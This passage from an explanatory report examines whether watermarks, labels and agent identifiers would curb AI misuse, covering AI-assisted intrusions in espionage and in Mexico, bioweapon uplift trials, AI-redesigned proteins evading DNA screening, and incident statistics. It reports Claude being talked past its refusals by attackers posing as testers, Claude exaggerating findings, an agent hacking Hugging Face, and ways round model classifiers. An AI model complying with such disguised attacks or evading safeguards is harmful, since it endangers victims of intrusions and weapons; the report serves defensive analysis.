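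Outsiders had trouble checking Anthropic's account. Anthropic published no *indicators of compromise*, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which reports on intrusions usually include. Other organisations can look for these in their own records, and *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that they let other victims recognise the same campaign. CyberScoop reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about the omission and said the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Another consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack.

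Anthropic replied that it had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. That may have helped those organisations defend themselves, but the public still has to rely on Anthropic's account of how much of the work the AI did and of the link to China. Beaumont's point about the techniques is less damaging, because Anthropic itself wrote that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. If he is right that existing defences can detect these techniques, they can do so whether a person or an AI uses them.

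### The breach of Mexican government agencies

The evidence is better for a series of intrusions in Mexico, because two outside companies examined material the attacker left behind. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government organisations. The stolen data included tax and voter records, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

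Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, a firm that specialises in industrial systems, to help analyse the attack on a water utility serving the Monterrey area. This much outside scrutiny is unusual. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks that used or may have used AI, and only 57 of them have reports from two or more independent publishers.

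Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 recovered items, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Claude did most of the technical work, while the GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude wrote one program that was 17,000 lines long and named it "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR".

The attacker showed little knowledge of industrial equipment and had not set out to target it, but Claude identified one server as a possible route to the utility's control systems and tried many passwords on it. None worked. Dragos found no new techniques and no sign that the attacker reached the control systems. The AI mainly helped by cutting the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours.

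### Who had to be deceived

The attackers didn't need to disguise the AI's input to the utility's computers as a person's typing. If a program has a flaw that lets an outsider run commands, the right input triggers it whether a person or an AI wrote that input. Otto reports that, according to Google, automated attack tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed.

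Attackers try to hide the intrusion itself. The extortionist, for example, had Claude disguise malicious programs as ordinary software. But hackers were doing this long before AI, and a defender who sees through the disguise will remove the program whether a person or an AI wrote it. An attacker may also have to trick an employee into giving up a password, and this kind of phishing mostly doesn't depend on hiding AI either.

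The important deception was aimed at the AI company. In both 2025 campaigns, the operators misrepresented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing. In the Mexican attack, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*.

Anthropic already knew that its own model was doing the work, so it didn't need a provenance signal. It needed to know whether the owners of the targeted computers had agreed. Professional testers break into systems with permission and use many of the same tools, so what separates a test from a crime is often a contract that the AI company has not seen. Requiring proof of permission before allowing the riskiest work would address the deception more directly than a provenance signal would, but it would also burden honest testers.

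### Passwords, malicious code and ransom notes

A stolen password fails the first step of the five-step test because no signal exists. Its owner chose it, and changing even one character to add a mark would stop it from working. Requiring a second proof of identity at login gives some protection against anyone who has the password, human or AI.

Malicious code can contain a watermark, but usually a weak one. A wrong bracket or command can break the program, so at many points the model has only one acceptable choice.

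If the watermark raises the share of favoured words from 50 to 60 per cent, as in the discussion of influence campaigns, a 400-word passage of prose with free choice throughout would contain 40 more of them than expected by chance. Its score under the same formula would be 4, which is strong evidence of a watermark. If only one word in ten is free in a 400-word script, the watermark affects only 40 words and adds four favoured ones. The score is then 0.4, which is indistinguishable from chance.

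Length can make up for this. If the 17,000-line program from Mexico had ten words to a line, with one in ten free, it would contain about 1,700 extra favoured words and score about 8, provided that little of the code was repeated. An investigator who recovered the program could then be confident that AI had written much of it. But the victim's computer may receive only a short command or a compiled program. Compiling translates code into machine instructions and discards the comments and most of the names, where the programmer had the most freedom.

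Even a strong mark would prevent an intrusion only if software checked for it before the code ran and then blocked the code. As with marked email, blocking marked code would also stop a lot of honest work.

Attackers could also remove the watermark. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malicious software. When a product had detected it, the agents rewrote the software until it went undetected. If security products started looking for watermarks, the same process could remove them.

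A ransom note, by contrast, is ordinary prose and may be long enough to carry a clear watermark. The watermark could survive and reach the victim, but the note arrives after the theft, so a hospital that learns AI wrote it still has to worry about its patients' records.

The notice might make the hospital doubt that the attacker has the records, because Claude often exaggerated its findings in the espionage campaign. A victim should ask for proof in any case, since human criminals also bluff. In an example note that Anthropic reconstructed from the extortion case, the attacker offers a list of the stolen files and some samples. Once the victim confirms that these are genuine, it makes little difference whether a human or an AI wrote the threat.

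### Recognising an automated attacker

Knowing that an attacker is automated could still help defenders before the damage is done. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider that Microsoft linked to a tool called CyberStrikeAI. The intruder planted remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes. A security team that takes half an hour to investigate an alert would be too late to protect any of them. A team that expects such attacks might let software disconnect a suspicious server immediately, even though it will sometimes disconnect a healthy one.

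Defenders have begun to treat such attacks as a separate problem. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives specific guidance on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use agent frameworks, which are software packages for running AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four of them succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure.

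Much of the benefit, however, comes from noticing the attacker's speed, which defenders can measure in their own records. An ordinary script that spreads across three servers in 13 minutes calls for the same response as an AI agent that does. Knowing that AI was used helps further when it lets defenders predict what the attacker will do next. For instance, if agents can rebuild a malicious program within hours, blocking one version achieves less than replacing the stolen password that let the attacker in.

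A notice that a connection comes from an AI agent would be most useful on a system that AI agents have no reason to contact. A company that keeps agents away from its payroll database could block every connection with such a notice, so an AI agent could in principle break in only by hiding that it is an AI. The company would learn much less from the notice on a public website, where customers' agents may shop or search.

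### Identifiers for AI agents

Watermarks and labels mark content, but an intrusion consists mostly of actions, such as logging in or copying a database. Some researchers have therefore proposed giving AI agents verifiable identifiers. An agent might sign each request with a cryptographic key, so that the website receiving it could check which company or person is responsible for the agent. Toby Walsh's related 2015 proposal required autonomous systems to identify themselves even to other machines.

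Attackers have good reason to leave the identifier out, and usually can. The Chinese group built its own framework around Claude and ran ordinary network tools through it. A signature that Anthropic added to Claude's text would not automatically appear on the traffic those tools sent. Attackers who run their own model can remove any code that signs requests.

Websites could respond by refusing automated requests without an identifier. The attacker would then have to disguise the agent as a person using a browser or as a conventional program that exchanges data over the internet. Hiding the AI would become more important than it is today, and attackers who did it badly would fail. But the check would protect only the systems that used it, and an attacker might find a flaw in a part of the system that handles requests before the check.

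Attackers could also steal identifiers, as they already steal the keys that customers use to pay for AI. Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign in spring 2026 entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' real owners. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included organisations linked to European political parties. A stolen agent identifier would also point investigators to the wrong person, though its owner could cancel it after discovering the theft.

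Identifiers are more clearly useful when the person responsible for an agent isn't trying to hide. Otto mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked the development platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, apparently without a specific target. If the agent's requests had carried an identifier, Hugging Face could have known whom to call.

### What the AI company can see

An AI company can use its account records to connect a request with a customer, without a watermark. It can also view many requests together, which can reveal a purpose that no single request does. In the espionage case, the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days tracing the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the affected organisations. In the extortion case, it banned the accounts and began building a detector for similar activity.

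Computer intrusions carried out with AI agents happen fairly often. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and its investigators had identified them. This figure does not measure how many offenders Anthropic missed, or how many returned with new accounts after being banned.

Account records do better than a watermark on the early steps of the test. They exist whether or not the output contains free choices, they don't have to remain intact in what reaches the victim, and the company that holds them can cut off the attacker's access. Their main weakness is that bans can come too late. Some intrusions in both 2025 campaigns succeeded before the bans, and in the Mexican case, Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts after the attacker had taken the data.

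Attackers who divide the work between AI companies make the pattern harder to see. In the Mexican case, Anthropic could see Claude building the tools and OpenAI could see GPT processing the results, but neither company's records covered the whole operation. When attackers use stolen keys, their activity appears under an innocent customer's name. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

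If attackers run a downloadable model themselves, no AI company has records of what they ask it. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* reports Google's finding that a group called UNC6508, whose targets match China's strategic interests, ran an open model inside its victims' own cloud systems. The group got free computing power and avoided the records that a commercial service would have kept. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, detection then depended more on the victims' own cloud security. The victims could have looked for an unexplained rise in computing use, but they would see no such rise if an attacker ran the model on a private machine.

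## Help with biological weapons

Nobody has publicly documented an AI-assisted biological attack, so the evidence comes from threat models, experiments and a few suspicious accounts. As in computer intrusions, the person seeking help has to hide their purpose from the AI company. They have no reason to hide that AI was used, because they are the one receiving its advice. Concealment matters more at a later step, when someone orders DNA and the supplier has to judge what the DNA would do.

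### A novice with expert advice

The usual worry is that AI could replace scarce expertise. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers individuals or small groups with modest resources who want to commit mass murder and use AI to obtain a known chemical or biological weapon. A capable model might help them far more than the public internet does, bringing novices up to the level of experts. Anthropic concentrates on biological threats that could start a pandemic, because even rare attempts could do enormous harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the other companies that have highlighted the risk.

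An attacker who asks AI for help with a biological weapon knows the advice comes from AI, so a watermark or label on it would give them no reason to stop. The victims would fall ill whether or not they knew AI was involved. The attacker has to deceive those who could refuse to help, namely the AI company, which might block the questions if it knew their purpose, and the suppliers of DNA and equipment, who might ask who is buying and why. An attacker advised by a human expert would have to tell the suppliers the same lies.

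A supplier might also read something the AI wrote, such as a letter explaining why a laboratory needs an order. A notice that AI had helped write the letter would arouse little suspicion, as with job applicants' CVs. The supplier would learn more by checking whether the laboratory exists.

The danger of this misuse depends mainly on uplift, which is how much AI adds to what a person could do with other tools. Anthropic first measured uplift by giving participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which the consulting firm Deloitte then graded. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average. People with a version of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, without safeguards scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much.

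Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was an uplift of 2.8 times, which corresponds to a score of 70 per cent. The 63 per cent score had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true uplift could have been above or below the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. All the participants made critical errors, which suggests that even the better plans would have failed.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

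Someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out, because much laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people usually learn by doing the work or watching someone else do it. The research group Active Site therefore ran a trial, reported by Hong and colleagues, to test whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work. It is the largest such trial so far.

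The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus, without using a dangerous one. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

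The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI reducing the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6 (95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62).

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The real rates were much lower, so the trial could easily have missed an important effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial like this would have detected the difference only 36 per cent of the time.

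Other measures point to a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

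The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret or combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they could not study between sessions and had only eight weeks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

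### Wrong advice from older models

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, went through the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it had often given them bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* offers this as an explanation for part of the result, which some people took as proof that text can't replace tacit knowledge.

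In one task, participants first chose materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right ones. But many had requested a mix of right and wrong options and, according to their notebooks, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people ended up with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), not the 21 per cent (12 of 56) that the original coding implied. The true rate may be lower, because those who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench. Still, practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and some of the remaining failures came from bad advice, which better models can correct.

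Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. But their evidence is about the quality of the models' answers, and a novice can still misunderstand a correct instruction or carry it out badly.

AI already helps novices a great deal with work that needs no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten people without a scientific background worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience worked on longer computing tasks. Novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and they did better than experts on some tasks.

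By September 2026, Anthropic would no longer say that its newest models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological questions. The additional risk from such models depends on everything else an attacker needs. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the wet lab trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double.

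### Scientists who disguised their access

The people in the few real cases are very different from the novice in the threat model. Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which working scientists, several in state-supported programmes, used Claude for research that could serve medicine or weapons. They got around Anthropic's ban on use from their regions, and some obscured the purpose of their research. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

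One platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. It routed their requests through servers in the United States, and its developers built a way to use a more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. In another case, a reseller's customer had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour. If that application had carried a notice of AI use, the funder would have known how the scientist wrote it, but would still have had to judge whether anyone should do the research.

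Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before publication, took a darker view of the cases than Anthropic. He called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Outsiders can't easily tell which view is right, because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and biological agents. It had good reason to, since naming the scientists could endanger them.

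Under either interpretation, the scientists hid their location, their identity or the nature of their work, and a provenance signal would not have revealed any of these.

### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

Many biology projects require made-to-order DNA, which laboratories usually buy from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and investigate close matches. AI can now weaken this check by making a dangerous sequence look less like those in the database.

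What a protein does depends largely on the shape its chain of amino acids folds into. Design software can propose a chain that differs from a natural protein's but should fold into nearly the same shape. The supplier's software may then fail to recognize the DNA that encodes the new chain, even if the protein would do the same harm, which lets the customer hide the product's function.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They used freely available design software to rework 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 variants. Most of the original proteins were toxins, and a few came from viruses (AIChE, *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity*, 2025). The researchers used another AI program to predict which variants were likely to fold properly, then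 sent the sequences to four developers of screening software.

The screening tools recognised nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool flagged only about 23 per cent of the variants. The researchers warned the developers, most of whom updated their software. Average detection then rose to 72 per cent, according to eWeek, while Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the updated tools missed only about 3 per cent of variants. The two figures probably cover different groups of variants. The researchers emphasised improvement on variants that were likely to keep their function, and a variant that had lost its function would not work as a weapon.

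All of this was done on computers, so nobody knew how many of the variants would have worked. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins to test whether redesigned versions keep their function. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) interpret the results as reassuring because the design software they tested may not yet be able to change a protein enough to escape the updated tools without destroying its function.

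Their own 2026 study tested whether a customer could avoid detection by ordering a redesigned gene in pieces. Two of the four tools, with no further changes, reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. That is a quarter of the screening length set for suppliers by a 2024 US framework. Newer versions of the other two tools also improved. However, the researchers had chosen redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools already detected when whole. The study therefore shows that cutting up a recognisable gene does little to hide it, but provides no evidence about the variants that the tools had missed when whole.

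Even a tool that misses 3 per cent of variants can be a strong defence if suppliers respond to a flag by investigating the customer. Suppose a customer orders ten variants and the tool has an independent 97 per cent chance of flagging each one. The chance that it misses at least one is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰), but the chance that it misses all ten is practically zero. A supplier that refused only the flagged variants might therefore still ship a dangerous one, but a supplier that stopped the whole order after any flag and investigated the customer would almost certainly prevent this.

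### Watermarks in designed proteins

A supplier would learn little about a protein's function from a notice that AI designed it, because biologists use the same software to design medicines and enzymes. Hardly any orders are malicious. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity policy at the DNA company Twist Bioscience and co-wrote the study, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins.

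Honest use of AI makes the mark weaker evidence of malice, as it does in email, and malicious orders are far rarer than malicious emails. In an invented example, one order in a million is malicious, and every malicious order carries an AI mark, as do 5 per cent of honest orders. The chance that a marked order is malicious is then only one in 50,000, which is too low for a supplier to refuse customers on that basis. The supplier could use the mark to decide which orders to examine with slower and more expensive methods, but an attacker would avoid that examination by using software that adds no mark. The supplier would do better to examine any order whose function it can't identify.

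Researchers have nevertheless begun to develop watermarks for protein design. *FoldMark* (2024) proposes one to help track and audit the use of design software, citing both copyright and biological weapons. *MARCO* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't require retraining the design model. Its watermark is "radioactive", meaning it carries over to other models trained on the marked output. This is useful to a company that wants to prove a rival copied its model.

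Both methods put the mark in the file where the design software describes the protein's three-dimensional structure. A DNA supplier normally receives only the DNA sequence, not that file. The supplier could predict the structure from the sequence, but the prediction would probably lack the small adjustments that make up the mark, so the supplier might have nothing to check.

A watermark in the sequence itself would reach the supplier. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, a review of possible safeguards, lists watermarks for digital sequences and for synthetic DNA as separate options. Most amino acids can be spelled several ways in DNA, so software could hide a pattern in the choice of spelling, much as a text watermark hides one in choices such as "overcast" or "grey". But anyone can respell a gene to remove the pattern without changing the protein, just as anyone can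 reword a text to remove its watermark.

Investigators who find a suspicious sample after an accident or attack are the people most likely to benefit from a protein watermark. If the mark survived, it could show them which design tool someone had used, but they would probably need the tool's records to find the user, as with the Grok images. A radioactive mark could also point to the wrong tool, because a copied model's designs might carry the original's mark. Tracing might deter a scientist at a known institution, but it would do much less to deter an attacker who expects to die or who uses unmarked software.

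### Checking requests, customers and orders

| Safeguard | Who checks | When | What the check can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the model | AI company | When the user asks | A dangerous request | Models that run on private computers |
| Customer checks | DNA supplier | Before shipping | Who is ordering and why | Insiders and convincing fronts |
| Order screening | DNA supplier | Before shipping | Resemblance to a known danger | Harmful proteins that resemble nothing known |
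| Protein watermark | Anyone with the detector | Mostly after harm | The design tool | Tools that add no mark |

Safeguards in the model act earliest. Anthropic protects its more capable models with *classifiers*, programs that screen requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. It pays up to $45,000 to anyone who finds a new general way around them. In one of the five cases, the classifiers forced a researcher to use Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.

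In the two cases about toxins and venoms, the classifiers let nearly everything through. Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, but the scientists were working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't judge intent in such work, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. No company can vet the users of free design software like the kind in the *Science* paper, since anyone can download it.

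The DNA supplier can still check what those people order. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes that an order shows both what someone wants and who wants it. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that screening the order can detect a known danger even when the customer looks respectable, while checking that the customer's institution is real and their stated purpose plausible can stop a suspicious buyer whose order looks harmless. Both checks work equally well whether the buyer got advice from a textbook, a colleague or a chatbot.

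These checks work only if suppliers carry them out. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, introduced voluntary standards in 2009, and the United States issued guidance in 2010, according to *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect AI-enabled biological threats. The Institute for Progress counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

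Order screening will also weaken if design software becomes able to make working proteins that are unlike any in the database. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes screening for what a protein would do, beginning with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues report that no such tool is ready for use, and that a short piece of DNA may not contain enough information to reveal its function. In that case, the supplier would have to examine the customer and the customer's other orders.

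Customer checks can also fail because customers may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic's report describes the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If a supplier or AI company had asked one of those misled researchers what an order was for, the researcher would have given a false answer without knowing it.

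## What incident records and threat models say about concealment

Well-documented cases of AI misuse may not be typical. Researchers have also collected hundreds of incidents from news reports, and the FBI has begun to count crime complaints that mention AI. Both kinds of record probably miss many cases in which the offender hid the use of AI, so neither can show what share of misuse depends on hiding it.

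### News reports from 2023 and early 2024

For *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They used keyword searches and software that scans social media, blogs and news sites. Two of them labelled each case with the tactics involved. The cases include the New Hampshire robocalls and a $25 million payment made after a faked video call, evidently the Arup case. The collection is now mainly of historical interest because it predates AI agents that can run accounts or break into computers with little supervision.

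Nearly nine in ten cases exploited what AI can do, mostly in ways that needed little technical skill. The rest attacked AI systems themselves, and almost all of those were researchers' demonstrations. The most common goals were to influence opinion (27 per cent), to make money from products and services (21 per cent) and to commit fraud (18 per cent). Marchal and colleagues describe these figures as shares of cases, but they calculated them from 249 tactic labels, because one case could involve several tactics.

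### What each tactic hid

The collection doesn't record what each offender was hiding, but the definitions and examples allow a rough sorting. The table covers the 219 labels for misuse of AI's abilities and leaves out the 30 for attacks on AI systems.

| Tactic | Labels | Share | Would revealing the AI usually stop it? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 55 | 25% | Yes |
| Creating fake personas | 31 | 14% | Doubtful |
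| Fabricating evidence, documents or events | 29 | 13% | Doubtful |
| Altering a real person's likeness | 20 | 9% | Doubtful |
| Producing or spreading content at scale | 34 | 16% | No |
| Sexual images of adults | 22 | 10% | No |
| Copying someone's work | 11 | 5% | No |
| Sexual images of children | 9 | 4% | No |
| Tailoring attacks to a target | 5 | 2% | No |
| Imitating a brand or product | 3 | 1% | No |

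Impersonation usually fails if the target learns that the voice or face is synthetic. It can still work as parody, which accounted for four of the 55 labels, or when a scammer claims that a celebrity approved the clone.

Each of the three doubtful tactics includes some cases that depend on hiding the use of AI and some that mostly do not. Fake personas include automated crowds, which lose their force once readers know that no people are involved, and invented experts, where readers mainly need to know who is behind them. A fabricated photograph of an explosion is worthless as evidence if viewers know that AI made it, but nine of the 29 fabrication labels came from profit-making schemes such as clickbait articles, where the falsehood matters more than who or what wrote it. The altered likenesses include photographs of detained Indian wrestlers changed to show them smiling, which would deceive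 nobody if labelled as AI-altered, but also campaign pictures of an Argentine presidential candidate as a soldier in battle, which few voters would have mistaken for photographs.

Some of the "no" judgements are also debatable. Someone who bought an AI-written imitation of a specialist's book might not have bought it if the shop had labelled it as AI-written. Two of the 22 labels for sexual images of adults were for fraud, a category that includes blackmail. In blackmail, it matters whether people believe the picture is real. By contrast, the websites that imitated ChatGPT and Google's Bard attracted people who were looking for an AI, so a notice that AI was involved would have reassured them.

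About a quarter of the labels describe misuse that depends in principle on hiding that AI was used if only impersonation counts, and the share rises to 62 per cent if all the doubtful tactics are included. Neither figure is weighted by harm, so a parody and a $25 million fraud each add one label.

### Later incident databases

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from two public databases, including accidents and deliberate misuse. They found malicious use in 198 incidents, about 40 per cent. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI.

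Their closest category to concealment is "undisclosed or unwelcome use", which they applied to 80 incidents. It covers situations in which people expected human skill, work or creativity, such as students cheating with AI or companies replacing artists with it. The 80 incidents can't be used as a count of hidden AI use, because the category can include unwelcome use that is open. Students who cheat have to hide the AI from their teachers, but an artist can lose work to a publisher that says it uses AI.

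Li and colleagues argue that provenance records and detection can reduce scams, fraud and extortion. To show that fakes can do real damage, they cite a dip in the US stock market caused by an AI image of an explosion at the Pentagon. But they did not test whether a mark would have survived and reached the people deceived. They also found that every tool they could identify behind a fake nude was built on an open model, which people can modify so that it adds no mark.

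A more recent study, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), found 296 deepfake incidents in one of the same databases, from March 2017 to September 2025. It notes that no regulator counts deepfakes, so researchers have no independent figure to check the database against. The median reporting delay since 2021 has been one day, which suggests that the database mostly contains fakes that someone exposed quickly, though the delay would also be short if the database's editors dated incidents by their first news report.

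### Complaints to the FBI that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints directly from victims, so its records don't depend on what journalists choose to cover. In 2025 it began tagging complaints that mention AI. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

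| Type of complaint | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of that type | Losses in those complaints | Share of that type's losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | 3.5% | $1.4 million | 5.2% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |

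In business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate a company's email or other communications to obtain payments. The year's AI-related losses from it were slightly larger than Arup's loss in a single fraud, so one big case could nearly double the annual total. For harassment, the amount of money lost is a poor measure of the harm.

The breakdown by type of crime, which has more rows than the table above, adds up to only about 13,500 complaints, so the type of crime in the other 8,900 is unclear.

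The tag means only that the complaint mentions AI, so it can produce both false positives and false negatives. Someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" program would count even if the scammer had used no AI. So would a victim who mistook webcam footage stolen by the FaceStealer hackers for a deepfake. But a victim who never suspected AI would not count, even if the scammer had used it.

The FBI thinks such omissions are common. It compares the $632 million with the more than $8.6 billion lost to all investment fraud, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. This is probably true, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because scammers also steal from investors without using AI.

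*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the tagged complaints with those about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI associates with synthetic media. There were about 61,600 cryptocurrency complaints in 2025, with losses of $7.2 billion. If AI played a part in all of them, the losses from AI-assisted investment fraud were more than 11 times the tagged amount. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) cites FBI reports for losses "in the billions" from fraud using synthetic media, but the FBI's first count of all AI-related complaints put losses at less than $1 billion.

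Evidence from inside the scam industry also suggests that victims notice little of the AI used on them. The romance-baiting workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed most recently all used ChatGPT, yet fewer than 3 per cent of romance complaints to the FBI mention AI. But the workers had little need to hide that it helped them with wording and translation, so even an accurate count of AI-assisted fraud would overstate how much fraud depends on hiding the use of AI.

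### Cases missing from the record

A simple formula shows how much the missing cases matter:

true share = ks ÷ (ks + 1 − s)

- **s** is the share of recorded cases that depend on hiding AI.
- **k** is how many times likelier a case is to enter the record if it does not depend on hiding AI.

The table applies the formula to the low and high estimates from the 2023–24 collection.

| k | True share if the record shows 25% | True share if the record shows 62% |
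|---:|---:|---:|
| ⅓ | 10% | 35% |
| 1 | 25% | 62% |
| 3 | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | 77% | 94% |

Nobody knows k, or even whether it is above 1. The main reason to expect a high value is that successful concealment keeps cases out of the record. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them that AI had been used. If the student had kept quiet, there might be no record of the case.

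Child sexual abuse material is counted whether or not it deceives anyone. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to *The Deepfakes We Missed*.

Other biases push k down. Marchal's and Li's groups both warn that sensational cases attract more coverage, and a deepfaked executive is more sensational than malicious code. Impersonation of a real person also tends to be discovered afterwards. The Arup employee learned he had been deceived when he contacted the head office, whereas someone who loses money to an invented girlfriend may never find out who or what wrote her messages.

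Victims of openly synthetic images may also stay silent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of evidence on AI risks, cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. That is about 350 people, compared with 22 labels for such images of adults in the 2023–24 collection.

Surveys can correct the count for harms that victims know about, but they miss deceptions that victims never noticed. Offenders' own files, like those that Gambit Security recovered after the Mexican intrusions, would be a better source because they can show which tools an offender used and whom the offender lied to. However, investigators obtain such files only from offenders who made a mistake or got caught.

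### What limits offenders besides detection

A threat model sets out the steps an offender must complete. Writers on threat models usually name an obstacle other than the risk that a victim will notice the AI. Anderljung and Hazell call these steps the "Misuse Chain" in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). An offender acquires the necessary abilities and resources, only some of them from AI, and uses them in a way that harms people. Society can restrict the abilities, limit the harm or respond afterwards.

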